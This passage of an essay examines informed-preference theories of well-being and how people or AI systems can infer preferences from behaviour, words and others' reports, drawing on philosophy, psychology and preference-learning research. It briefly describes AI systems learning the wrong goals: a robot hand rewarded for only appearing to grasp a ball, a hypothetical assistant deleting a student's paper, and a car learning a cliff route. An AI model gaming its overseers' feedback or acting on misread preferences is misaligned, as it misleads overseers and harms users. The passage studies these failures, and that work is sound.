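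Maya's case shows why. Suppose she first hears the choir at its best and only then learns about the draughty hall and the quarrels over seating. She may be charmed by the music and put up with the rest. If she learns about the quarrels first, she may listen to the same concert with irritation. She learns the same facts either way, but she might end up with different preferences, and nothing in the facts would show which preference was the informed one. The theory's defenders can accept that some questions about her good have no single answer. But that is a real concession, because the theory was meant to settle hard choices between very different lives, and those are the choices most likely to be left open.

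### Experiences that change the person who judges them

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem for people who must decide without an adviser. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way. Some also change what she cares about most. Having a first child can do both. A would-be parent cannot work out beforehand how much she would value the experience, because she doesn't know what it will be like for her. If she has the child, she may come to judge her life by values she doesn't have now.

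The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew answers the first half of this argument by treating a person's future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose Maya thinks singing has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her, a 40 per cent chance of being worth 60, and a 30 per cent chance of being worth 90. Its expected value is 3 + 24 + 27 = 54. If an evening at home is worth 50, she has reason to join, although she can't imagine how singing would feel. If she thought the worst outcome more likely, she could have reason to refuse.

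Other people's testimony can supply the probabilities. Elizabeth Harman, among others, has argued that someone can learn from parents how good parenthood is likely to be for a person like her, even if the parents cannot convey what it is like. Paul objects that this requires a person to set aside her own view of her future and decide one of the most personal questions in her life from facts about strangers. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to choose by imagining herself in each life, but it doesn't show that the choice is irrational. People take medicines based on other patients' results without feeling that they have betrayed themselves.

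The second half of Paul's argument is harder to answer, because testimony can't show which set of values should decide. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes one person who would prefer whichever life she chose and another who would prefer whichever life she didn't choose. Neither of the second person's possible selves is a neutral judge, because her choice changes her standards. If she marries, she adopts exacting ideals and finds that her marriage falls short. If she stays single, she is less exacting and wishes she had married.

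In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values together. Suppose Maya now values joining at 40 and staying at home at 60. If she joined, she would come to value singing at 80, while if she stayed at home, she would still value her evenings at 60. If her present and future values count equally, joining and staying at home both score 60. She should join if her future values deserve more than half the weight, and stay at home if they deserve less. With this method, she can choose rationally once she has chosen the weights. But the method needs a common scale for the values of different selves, and she can't work out by arithmetic alone how much a self she may never become should count.

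Paul's problem also affects Lonnie-Plus. If nobody can know what an experience is like without having it, a fully informed self must have had it, and may want it only because it changed her. Railton recognises a similar difficulty when he warns that giving someone the information she lacks may disturb the preferences one hoped to measure. The problem is mild for a choir, because Maya can attend two rehearsals and learn most of what she needs to know with her values largely intact, but there is no such trial for becoming a parent.

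### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, and that psychological processes distort those preferences. They see no good reason to think such an agent exists.

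A diner takes whichever of two desserts is at the front of the counter. She knows what both desserts are, believes nothing false about them and makes no error of logic. Being drawn to the nearer plate isn't a mistake in reasoning, so correcting her reasoning would not reveal which dessert she "really" prefers. The same problem arises with constructed preferences, such as the prices students gave for a keyboard after writing down an irrelevant number.

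Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that an informed preference need not be hidden. He distinguishes three kinds of preference. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have. Informed preferences are the ones they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He thinks the critics' arguments succeed against theories of welfare based on actual or ideal preferences, but fail against those based on informed preferences.

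As an example, he uses an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as clearly better for a person only if she never chooses the other when the first is available. If her choice varies with something like the position of a plate, they leave the question open, unless she demonstrably misunderstood her options. On this approach, a student who would offer $16 for the keyboard after seeing one number and $56 after seeing another has no true price. But an observer can still say, without assuming she has an exact price in mind, that she would apparently buy it at $10 and refuse it at $80, whatever number she saw.

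*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) defends corrected preferences in another way, by appealing to structural rationality. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever mental process produced them. If Maya prefers the choir to the cinema, the cinema to staying at home, and staying at home to the choir, her preferences run in a circle. An observer can see that something has to change without assuming there is a rational Maya inside her. Fumagalli cites evidence that people who notice such circles in their choices are often willing to revise them. But Maya could break the circle by changing any one of the three preferences, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one she should change.

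So Infante and colleagues are right that removing errors often leaves no unique answer, though it often leaves a partial one, as their critics argue. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI systems that learn from people's preferences. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or under pressure from her family, and her choices would be the same either way. Economists can exclude choices made under distorting conditions, but a ranking of options doesn't show which conditions are distorting or how much information is enough. Edelman and colleagues conclude that these judgements depend on ideas about what is worth caring about, which have to come from outside the ranking.

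### When people with disabilities rate their lives highly

These difficulties become practical when two groups judge the same kind of life differently. For *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, though most outsiders would expect it to be poor. If an informed preference depends on knowing what a life is like, people with disabilities seem better placed to judge. But the disagreement has several possible explanations, and they have different implications.

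The outsiders may be wrong. They may think about the wheelchair and forget the rest of the day, or picture the first week after an accident instead of the tenth year. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) prompted 49 kidney patients and 49 healthy people to record their moods at intervals over a week. The two groups' moods did not differ reliably, although healthy people expected the patients to feel much worse.

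A second possibility is that the insiders have adapted. They could have learned new skills, found work that suits them and discovered pleasures they had overlooked, in which case their lives have improved. They could also have stopped hoping for things they would still be glad to have. But some people have not adapted at all, such as someone deaf from birth, who has no earlier hearing life to get over. Adaptation can also be incomplete. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in large German and British surveys from before they became disabled to several years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. His results are strong evidence that people do not get used to everything, but they do not show that outsiders' forecasts were correct, because he did not ask for any.

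Finally, the two groups may use the scale differently. A woman with chronic pain who rates her health at 8 out of 10 may mean that it is good for someone with her condition, while a healthy person who predicts 4 may be comparing her with himself. They could agree about what her days are like and still give different numbers. Different uses of the scale cannot easily explain Lucas's results, because people who had lowered their standards would have given higher ratings, hiding part of the fall.

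*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Dylan Smith and colleagues, 2006) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. It found that people whose colostomy had been reversed valued life with one less than people who still had one. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because both groups had lived with a colostomy. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have come to accept something they could not change. Or both groups may have been right by their own values, as in Bykvist's example of the marriage.

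People want more than enjoyment, so an observer who learns that people with a disability enjoy their days as much as anyone still doesn't know whether they would choose a cure, or even see one as an improvement.

### The fox and the grapes

People may be content only because they have adapted to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrates this in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If well-being consisted in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox would not make him worse off, which Elster thinks is absurd. The fox's preference formed without his noticing, because it spared him frustration, so it is poor evidence of what would be good for him.

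Elster accepts some preferences that fit a person's circumstances. Someone who knows that she will never be a concert pianist may deliberately cultivate a love of listening. Someone else may try living in the country and find, through experience, that she prefers it to the city. Elster distinguishes these cases from the fox's by how the preference came about. He suggests testing whether the preference lasts when the restriction is lifted, because one that only makes the best of a restriction should tend to reverse, while one learned from experience should remain.

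Suppose a school choir turned Maya away when she was eleven, and she has thought choirs dull ever since. Thirty years later, a colleague invites her to join one. If her contempt vanishes within a week, it was probably sour grapes. If it persists, we learn less, because a dislike that began as consolation can harden into a habit over that time. It can also become a real taste. She may have filled her evenings with reading that she now loves for its own sake, and that love isn't a mistake just because a rejection led to it.

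The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned against using adaptation to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. Anyone who is already certain that disability is bad can attribute every happy report to adaptation, so no report could count against the belief. People once explained away the contentment of other minorities just as easily. The origin of a preference gives an observer reason to look further, but the observer needs more evidence before discounting it, such as a false belief that sustains it or a sign that the person would abandon it if they had a real alternative.

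If the fox thinks the grapes are sour when they are sweet, he is wrong about the grapes, and tasting one would correct him. If he admits they are sweet but says he no longer cares for sweet things, no single fact would change his mind. To call him mistaken then, an observer would have to decide which of his tastes are really his own.

### One mistake at a time

In all these cases, correcting a specific mistake takes less than working out what a fully informed person would want. To correct Maya's belief about the solo, her colleague needs to know that the choir has no solos, and she needs to believe him when he tells her. He doesn't have to know how she would rank every life open to her, or whether she has a rational self underneath. Even Loeb (1995), who argues against full-information theories, grants that in simple cases a better-informed desire looks like progress. Some defenders of informed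 desires never required full information either. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately.

Errors of prediction are harder to correct than errors of fact. If Maya's forecast was biased because she was tired, no fact would remove the bias. Asking her again when she is rested, or letting her try a rehearsal, could change her preference as well as correct it.

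Working out what Maya would want if she knew everything requires far more. Her colleague would have to assume that the order in which she learned things made no difference, that one mind could take in all her possible lives without losing its character, and that he could tell which changes in her values were improvements. Maya can correct his guess about whether she would want to join if she knew there was no solo, but neither of them can check his guess about what she would want if she knew everything.

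## Can an observer tell a mistake from an unusual preference?

Before Maya's colleague can correct a mistake, he has to know that she has made one, and her refusal fits at least three explanations. She may dislike singing in a group and have chosen well. Fear may be misleading her about something she would love. Or she may like whatever she avoids, and always pick the options she likes least. All three predict that she will say no, so her refusal does not help him choose between them. It is surprisingly hard to say what evidence rules out the third explanation, though he would probably laugh at it.

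### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. Her reward function, *R*, describes how much she values each thing she could do in each situation. Her planner, *p*, is the way she turns those values into actions, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

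p(R) = π

An observer wants to know the reward function *R*, but at best he can learn the policy π, and the equation has far too many solutions for him to work out *R* from that. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, if only because a planner could ignore the values and produce the same policy regardless. If Maya values the choir at 20 and an evening at home at 60, and picks whatever she values more, she stays at home. She would also stay at home if she valued the choir at 80 and the evening at home still at 60, but picked whatever she valued less. The same ambiguity applies to her whole life, because reversing both her values and how she chooses leaves every action unchanged.

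Watching Maya for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do if the choir moved to Saturdays or if somebody dragged her to a rehearsal. Seeing her in enough different situations could tell him how she ranks her options if he knew that she always chose perfectly, but not if he doesn't know how well she chooses. Acting on a guess is also risky, because whatever the observer does, Maya could have a reward function under which his loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

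Economists face a similar problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from choices, explains that researchers cannot work out both what people want and what they believe from behaviour without further assumptions. In professional tennis, researchers can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they can infer from her serves what she believes about where to aim. Maya's colleague cannot do the same, because he is unsure both what she would enjoy and what she expects.

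### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not exclude the idea that Maya likes whatever she avoids, even though that idea sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes Maya's values and how she pursues them reverses both. The new program describes someone with the opposite values who behaves identically, and it is hardly any longer.

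Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one. Any planner and reward function that fit Maya's behaviour are enough to calculate her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. An observer can get close to that minimum by claiming that Maya is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does, or that she values nothing and just happens to behave this way. A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as how much fear distorts her forecasts and how far an irrelevant number raises the price she would pay for a keyboard. Taking the programs' running time into account does not solve the problem either.

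This argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they point out that people's judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and can change within one conversation. The argument about the two minus signs does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that an observer cannot use simplicity to tell what Maya likes from what she dislikes.

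### Does it help to ask her?

Asking Maya cannot settle the question, because speaking is also behaviour and her policy already includes everything she would say. "I would hate it" could come from someone who would hate the choir, from someone whose fear has misled her, or from someone who always says the opposite of what she feels. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that applies even to a lifetime of diaries and messages. Suppose two possible Mayas would leave the same archive, but one prefers the choir and the other prefers to stay at home. A procedure that uses only the archive must treat them alike. If it has a 70 per cent chance of being right about one, it has at most a 30 per cent chance of being right about the other, however long the archive is.

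The proof does not apply if the observer also has reliable declarations of what Maya prefers. Her words are evidence if she is more likely to say "I would hate it" when she would hate it than when she would not. This is an assumption about how her statements come about, and she cannot establish it by adding "I mean it", since someone who always said the opposite of what they meant might add that too. First-person authority is an assumption of this kind, but observers can make different ones. Someone who grew up where it is polite to refuse a first invitation may take her "no" as a request to be asked again.

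Psychologists who test people's forecasts also rely on an assumption of this kind. They usually compare a forecast with what the person later said she felt, so they have to assume that people can generally say how they feel at the time. This is reasonable, but no number of reports could prove it to someone who doubted all of them.

Even an observer who could look inside a person's head would need further assumptions to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards, and hope to flatter him by losing. The procedure she followed would show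 whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but to read it, the observer would need assumptions about which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### Inference with stated assumptions

An observer has to make assumptions, but he can state them and work out what follows. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) do this for a simulated person choosing between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. They assume that she usually does what seems best to her, with occasional random slips. This rules out the possibility that she likes whatever she avoids. They also allow that she may be wrong about which places are open and may give too much weight to rewards she can get soon. They model this impatience, called hyperbolic discounting, by dividing the value of a reward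 by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient she is.

Suppose she walks past the turning to the nearer doughnut shop and heads for the café, but goes into the other doughnut shop on the way. Let *k* be 1, a doughnut be worth 10, and the café be worth 20. When she sets out, the nearer doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is seven. A doughnut therefore seems worth 10/5 = 2 and the café 20/8 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the other doughnut shop, a doughnut seems worth the full 10, while the café is two steps away and seems worth only 20/3 (about 6.7). She gives in because she did not foresee the temptation.

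An observer can run this calculation backwards from her choices. If his assumptions are right, the café was worth more than 16 to her, because she set out for it, and less than 30, because she stopped for a doughnut. She therefore values the café more than the doughnut, although she ate the doughnut. If he assumed instead that she had no such weakness, he would struggle to explain why she did not go to the nearer doughnut shop, and would have to attribute her choice to a random mistake.

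In practice, the observer knows neither *k* nor the value of a doughnut. Evans and colleagues therefore consider many possible people, each with their own values, beliefs, impatience and tendency to slip. For each, they calculate how likely that person would be to take the observed route, and multiply this by how plausible the person seemed beforehand. This often leaves several explanations. Someone who reaches the café by a long detour may be avoiding the doughnuts because she knows her weakness, or she may have been on her way to the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

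In one test, the simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas the results of a model that left out the weakness favoured doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought that she preferred the café. That is close to an even split, and it shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either are right. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to check such models.

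Maya's colleague could reason similarly by checking whether her answer changes when he tells her there are no solos, or when he asks again once she is rested. But his conclusion would depend on the assumption that Maya tends to accept things she expects to like.

### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which weaknesses to consider. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn these weaknesses from behaviour instead. They simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned and used this to infer which squares they valued. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward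 a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

They also needed assumptions to do this. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, but this does not rule out someone who pursues the opposite of what she wants in every situation, so they added one of two further assumptions. When the network was given what people valued in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, its inferences for the rest earned about 90 per cent of the available reward on average. When it was given none of the values but started from the assumption that people choose nearly perfectly, it earned 86 per cent. Assuming perfect choice without learning any biases earned 67 per cent, and assuming perfect choice with random slips earned 80 per cent.

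For people who chose perfectly, removing the starting assumption of nearly perfect choice made the network better at predicting their moves but much worse at inferring what they wanted. It predicted 72 per cent of their moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent with the assumption. But the values it inferred obtained less than 3 per cent of the available reward, compared with 89 per cent with the assumption. Similarly, an AI that correctly predicts every invitation Maya will refuse may be unable to tell which ones she would have enjoyed.

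*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that a person may choose badly at first but improves with practice. It proves that an observer can infer her preferences in some such settings but not in others. The assumption suits someone trying out different hobbies. It is less helpful for Maya, who can't improve her choices about choirs through practice if she never goes to one.

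### When the assumed bias is wrong

Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. An AI that assumed he was giving in to short-term pleasures might conclude that he enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that he can write it again. In their simulations, an AI using an exact model of a perfect chooser earned 98 per cent of the available reward when people chose perfectly, but only 9 per cent when they made random slips.

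A person's bias can sometimes help an observer work out what she prefers, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could go for either of two rewards, but risks falling into a hole. If she is rational, she stays away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so an observer cannot tell which it is. If she is too optimistic, she takes the risk and goes for the one she values more, so an observer who knows that she is optimistic can infer her preference.

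Suppose Maya predicts 40 points of enjoyment from the choir and 60 from an evening at home. If her colleague assumes that fear has lowered her forecast for the choir by 30 points, he concludes that she would be happier singing. If he is wrong about the fear, he may never find out, because he will attribute every further refusal to fear.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer could detect a bias. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results as she perceives them. The observer sees only her choices. Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but she notices only half of its successes. She will treat it exactly as an unbiased person would treat an option that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If she misperceives every option in this way, no record of her choices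 can show whether she is biased or has worse options.

An observer who can intervene may do better by causing an option that a person trusts to fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, but someone with a strong enough confirmation bias, who dismisses evidence against what she already believes, keeps choosing it. The test does not detect the person who misses half of her successes, because she notices failures correctly and gives up too. It also works only if people otherwise learn and choose as Biechy and colleagues assume. Someone who enjoys failing would keep choosing the option even without confirmation bias.

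### How people read one another

People work out what their friends want every day. Alice's friends, for example, might judge whether she is playing poker for money or for Bob's sake by watching how she responds when he flirts with her and what she does if she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this extra behaviour seems to settle the question only because observers already assume that Alice is like other people. In principle, an agent could want Bob and still act in every situation like someone who wants money. No human is like that, but behaviour alone could not show an observer that Alice is human in this respect. Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people largely share such assumptions. They agree, for example, on when someone is angry and that drink impairs judgement.

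In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong traces these shared assumptions to the empathy that evolution gave human beings. An AI might lack that empathy, and could then predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational and want everything they do. A commenter called Veedrac objects that liking something is a real state of a person, not just an interpretation. Veedrac compares it to temperature, because some things would still be hotter than others even if someone designed a scale on which higher numbers meant colder. Armstrong denies that an outside observer would find any particular set of preferences in people. Even if true preferences exist, the practical problem remains, because someone reading a thermometer still has to know which way the scale runs.

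A few obvious assumptions can rule out absurd explanations of a person's choices, but they may not be enough to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. A commenter on another post by Armstrong says that he picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he takes as reason enough to reject the idea that he wants the opposite of what he pursues. Armstrong agrees that obvious assumptions exclude many absurd explanations, but doubts that a few of them would leave only sensible ones. In Maya's case, assuming that people usually pursue what they like rules out the idea that she likes whatever she avoids. It does not show whether she dislikes choirs or is misled by fear, because someone who usually pursues what she likes can still be wrong about one choir. To tell which is true, her colleague needs to know how fear affects people like her in situations like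 this.

Armstrong proposes finding out which assumptions people use to interpret each other and giving those assumptions to an AI, which could then use them to interpret anyone. Commenters object that identifying these assumptions is no easier than identifying preferences. Armstrong concedes this but thinks both can be identified. The commenters also worry that the AI would copy people's misjudgements. For example, it might share healthy people's mistaken view of how kidney patients feel.

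### What she believed when she gave feedback

Some recent research makes one of these assumptions explicit by modelling what a person believes when she judges something. This matters for AI because developers train many systems on human feedback, in which people rate or compare what a system does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the case of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to have grasped it. Training on that approval rewards the wrong behaviour. If the developers know what the viewers believed, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping instead.

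Lang and Forré treat a rating as a sum. Each feature a person believes is present contributes its value to her, multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present. Suppose Maya rates her colleague's choir at −5 because she believes it involves both group singing and a solo. An AI that knows there are no solos, but not that she expects one, would conclude that she values group singing at −5. An AI that knows what she believes can conclude only that the two features together are worth −5 to her. If she then gives +2 to a choir she knows has no solos, the second AI can infer that group singing is worth +2 to her and a solo −7.

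If Maya believed that every choir has solos, an observer could never use her ratings of choirs to tell the two values apart. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the things she rates vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show when a broader model, which allows for her actual beliefs among others, is good enough, because they do not expect developers to know anyone's beliefs exactly. The work is theoretical, and it assumes that people's ratings follow from their beliefs and values as the model describes.

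A person's beliefs about an AI can affect her feedback too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the short road, while someone with the same values who thinks it makes mistakes may prefer the long one. If the car learns from a person who overestimates its skill, it may drive off the cliff. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the system's abilities, and this changed which behaviour they preferred. An AI that ignored those beliefs would have wrongly inferred that people's values had changed.

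## How much weight should an AI give to her word, her choices and other people's experience?

Suppose an AI assistant handles Maya's messages and sees her colleague's invitation. It knows what she has said about choirs and which invitations she has accepted or refused, and it can look up how other newcomers felt about singing. The assistant can't infer her preference from this evidence without assumptions about how she chooses, but researchers have begun to measure how much an AI can learn from each kind of evidence when it makes ordinary assumptions.

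### Her word against her choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 adults in the United States to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and could look at their earlier choices while they wrote. They then made 13 more choices, each between a new pair of lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave the earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, and the written instructions to another. The copy with the choices predicted 74 per cent of the new choices correctly, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71 per cent.

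The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about one more correct prediction in 33. With no information about the person, the model still got 65 per cent right, because some lotteries appeal to nearly everyone. A person's instructions added about 6 points to that baseline, and her choices added about 9. Two past choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did, as long as they were not easy choices.

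People's instructions did worse than their choices mainly because people left things out. When Claude wrote instructions itself, using a participant's 13 choices, a copy that saw only those instructions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the participants'. The gap between choices and instructions was widest for people whose choices are hard to put into a rule. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice her preference should stay the same. Among people who never chose in this way, choices and instructions predicted about equally well.

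An AI that learns from such a person's choices will repeat the pattern, whether it is a mistake or a taste for certainty. If she would call it a mistake, a rule she wrote down calmly might be closer to what she wants, even though it predicts her behaviour less well. Ellis and Huang's test could not detect this because it counted only matches with people's later choices, which favours evidence from earlier choices. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices differ, for example because she is impatient.

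Participants were also poor judges of which source served them better. Their choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of them and their instructions for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two copies, 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance. Maya may have good reasons to decide for herself what her assistant learns from, but doing so would probably not improve its predictions.

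An AI that has both a person's instructions and her choices must decide which to follow when they conflict. The two copies of Claude disagreed about a quarter of the choices. When Claude had both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, did so in 49 per cent of its own conflicts. Ellis and Huang think that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. Someone who switches from one assistant to another may change how much her word counts without realising it.

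Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, draw a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They showed 50 office workers descriptions of emails, two at a time, and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. After making 15 choices each, participants ranked the four features by importance. On average they ranked urgency first, but effort explained their choices much better. Across the emails, the correlation with people's preference for help was 0.60 for effort and about zero for urgency.

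Lai and colleagues then compared simple rules for predicting the 750 choices. A rule based on the participants' rankings got 57.7 per cent right, one based on their behaviour got 61.3 per cent, and one that gave all four features equal weight got 58.9 per cent. The rule based on behaviour got 27 more choices right than the rule based on rankings.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as a complete inversion of people's preferences. The average ranks of urgency and effort were almost tied, at 2.06 and 2.18, but the rule based on the rankings gave urgency a weight of 40 per cent and effort only 30. The weights in the other rule came from participants' choices, and Lai and colleagues seem to have tested it on those same choices, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The study also used only 16 different emails, too few to rule out that urgency matters moderately.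 The "behaviour" was also an answer to a hypothetical question, since nobody received a draft.

The study fits the older evidence that people know what they want better than they know why. An assistant could reasonably trust a user who says she wants help with a particular email, but trust her less when she says which kinds of email she generally wants help with.

### What her choices leave out

All these percentages measure how well an AI predicted choices, not enjoyment. Maya's past refusals of group activities show only what she expected of them. Her choices are better evidence of what she enjoys when she made them after trying something. If she went to one pottery class and then signed up for a whole term, she probably liked it, though she may also have wanted the bowls she would make.

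Some developers hope to infer a person's motives from her behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what someone does on her computer, groups observations that seem to share a motive, and then combines the groups to reach broader conclusions. It might connect an overdue assignment with an afternoon spent reading about research careers, and conclude that a student loves learning but has taken on too much. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave its conclusions 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier system's. They gave them 1.30 for accuracy, slightly below the earlier system's 1.72.

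In a trial with 12 people, an assistant that used these conclusions also proposed actions that met participants' needs better. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the inferred motives were real. Maya might accept a false account of her motives from her assistant, just as Kate accepted her therapist's misreading of her feelings about her mother.

### Other people's experience

The assistant could ask people who have joined a choir what it is like. Gilbert and colleagues, in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), compared this kind of evidence with people's own imagination. Twenty-five female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some had seen the man's photograph and a short profile. Others knew only how another woman had rated her own date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors 49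 per cent smaller, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). All the women saw both kinds of information before the date, so both groups went into it knowing the same things.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and believed that another student would use it to classify their personality as one of three types. Everyone received the least flattering type. Some students had predicted their reaction after reading descriptions of all three types. Others had predicted it knowing only how one other person had felt about receiving the least flattering type, and their errors were 63 per cent smaller.

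People did not expect this. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 84 per cent of the women thought a profile and photograph would help them more to predict how a future date would go. Maya would probably also prefer a description of the choir to a stranger's score out of 100.

But the women could learn little from a man's photograph and favourite film about what five minutes of conversation with him would be like, whereas Maya has spent decades finding out how she feels in groups. Each prediction was also based on only one kind of information, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone would predict with both. It is a reason for the assistant to collect other people's ratings, but not to ignore Maya's own judgement.

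Other people's reports are less useful where tastes differ. In an interview for *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010), Gilbert guessed that if two random people ranked every possible human experience, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. He made an exception for questions like "What's your favorite number?", where answers vary widely. Even if he is right, that overlap would help little in Maya's case. Nearly everyone would rank both singing and a quiet evening above a toothache, but they could still disagree about which of the two is better.

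The more people disagree, the less useful one person's rating is for predicting another's. If newcomers' enjoyment of a choir has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of a large group will typically miss any one newcomer's enjoyment by about 20 points. A single newcomer's rating will typically miss by about 28 (20 × √2), because that person may be unusual too.

A grant report to the National Science Foundation on the team's later work states that strangers' reports were just as useful as friends', although people believed otherwise. Gilbert told Time that friends tend to share tastes, and their reports may be more useful than strangers' for activities that divide people more than the ones the researchers used. If Maya's closest friends dislike crowds as much as she does, their opinion of the choir should count for more than an average of everyone's.

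Gilbert also warns that other people's experience must be recent, because people remember poorly how happy they were. The assistant should therefore prefer a newcomer's rating, given on the way home from rehearsal, to one from someone who sang in a choir at university. It should also check whose ratings are missing. If 25 people come to a first rehearsal and 15 never return, the 10 who remain may rate the choir at 80, while the whole group would have averaged 55. Even ratings from all 25 would leave out people who, like Maya, expected to hate it and never came.

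### What language models add

Language models learn from human writing, including people's accounts of what they enjoyed and regretted, so an AI might be able to estimate how an experience would feel without finding anyone who has had it. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, using short stories about complete lives. The stories described people's work, families and friendships, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

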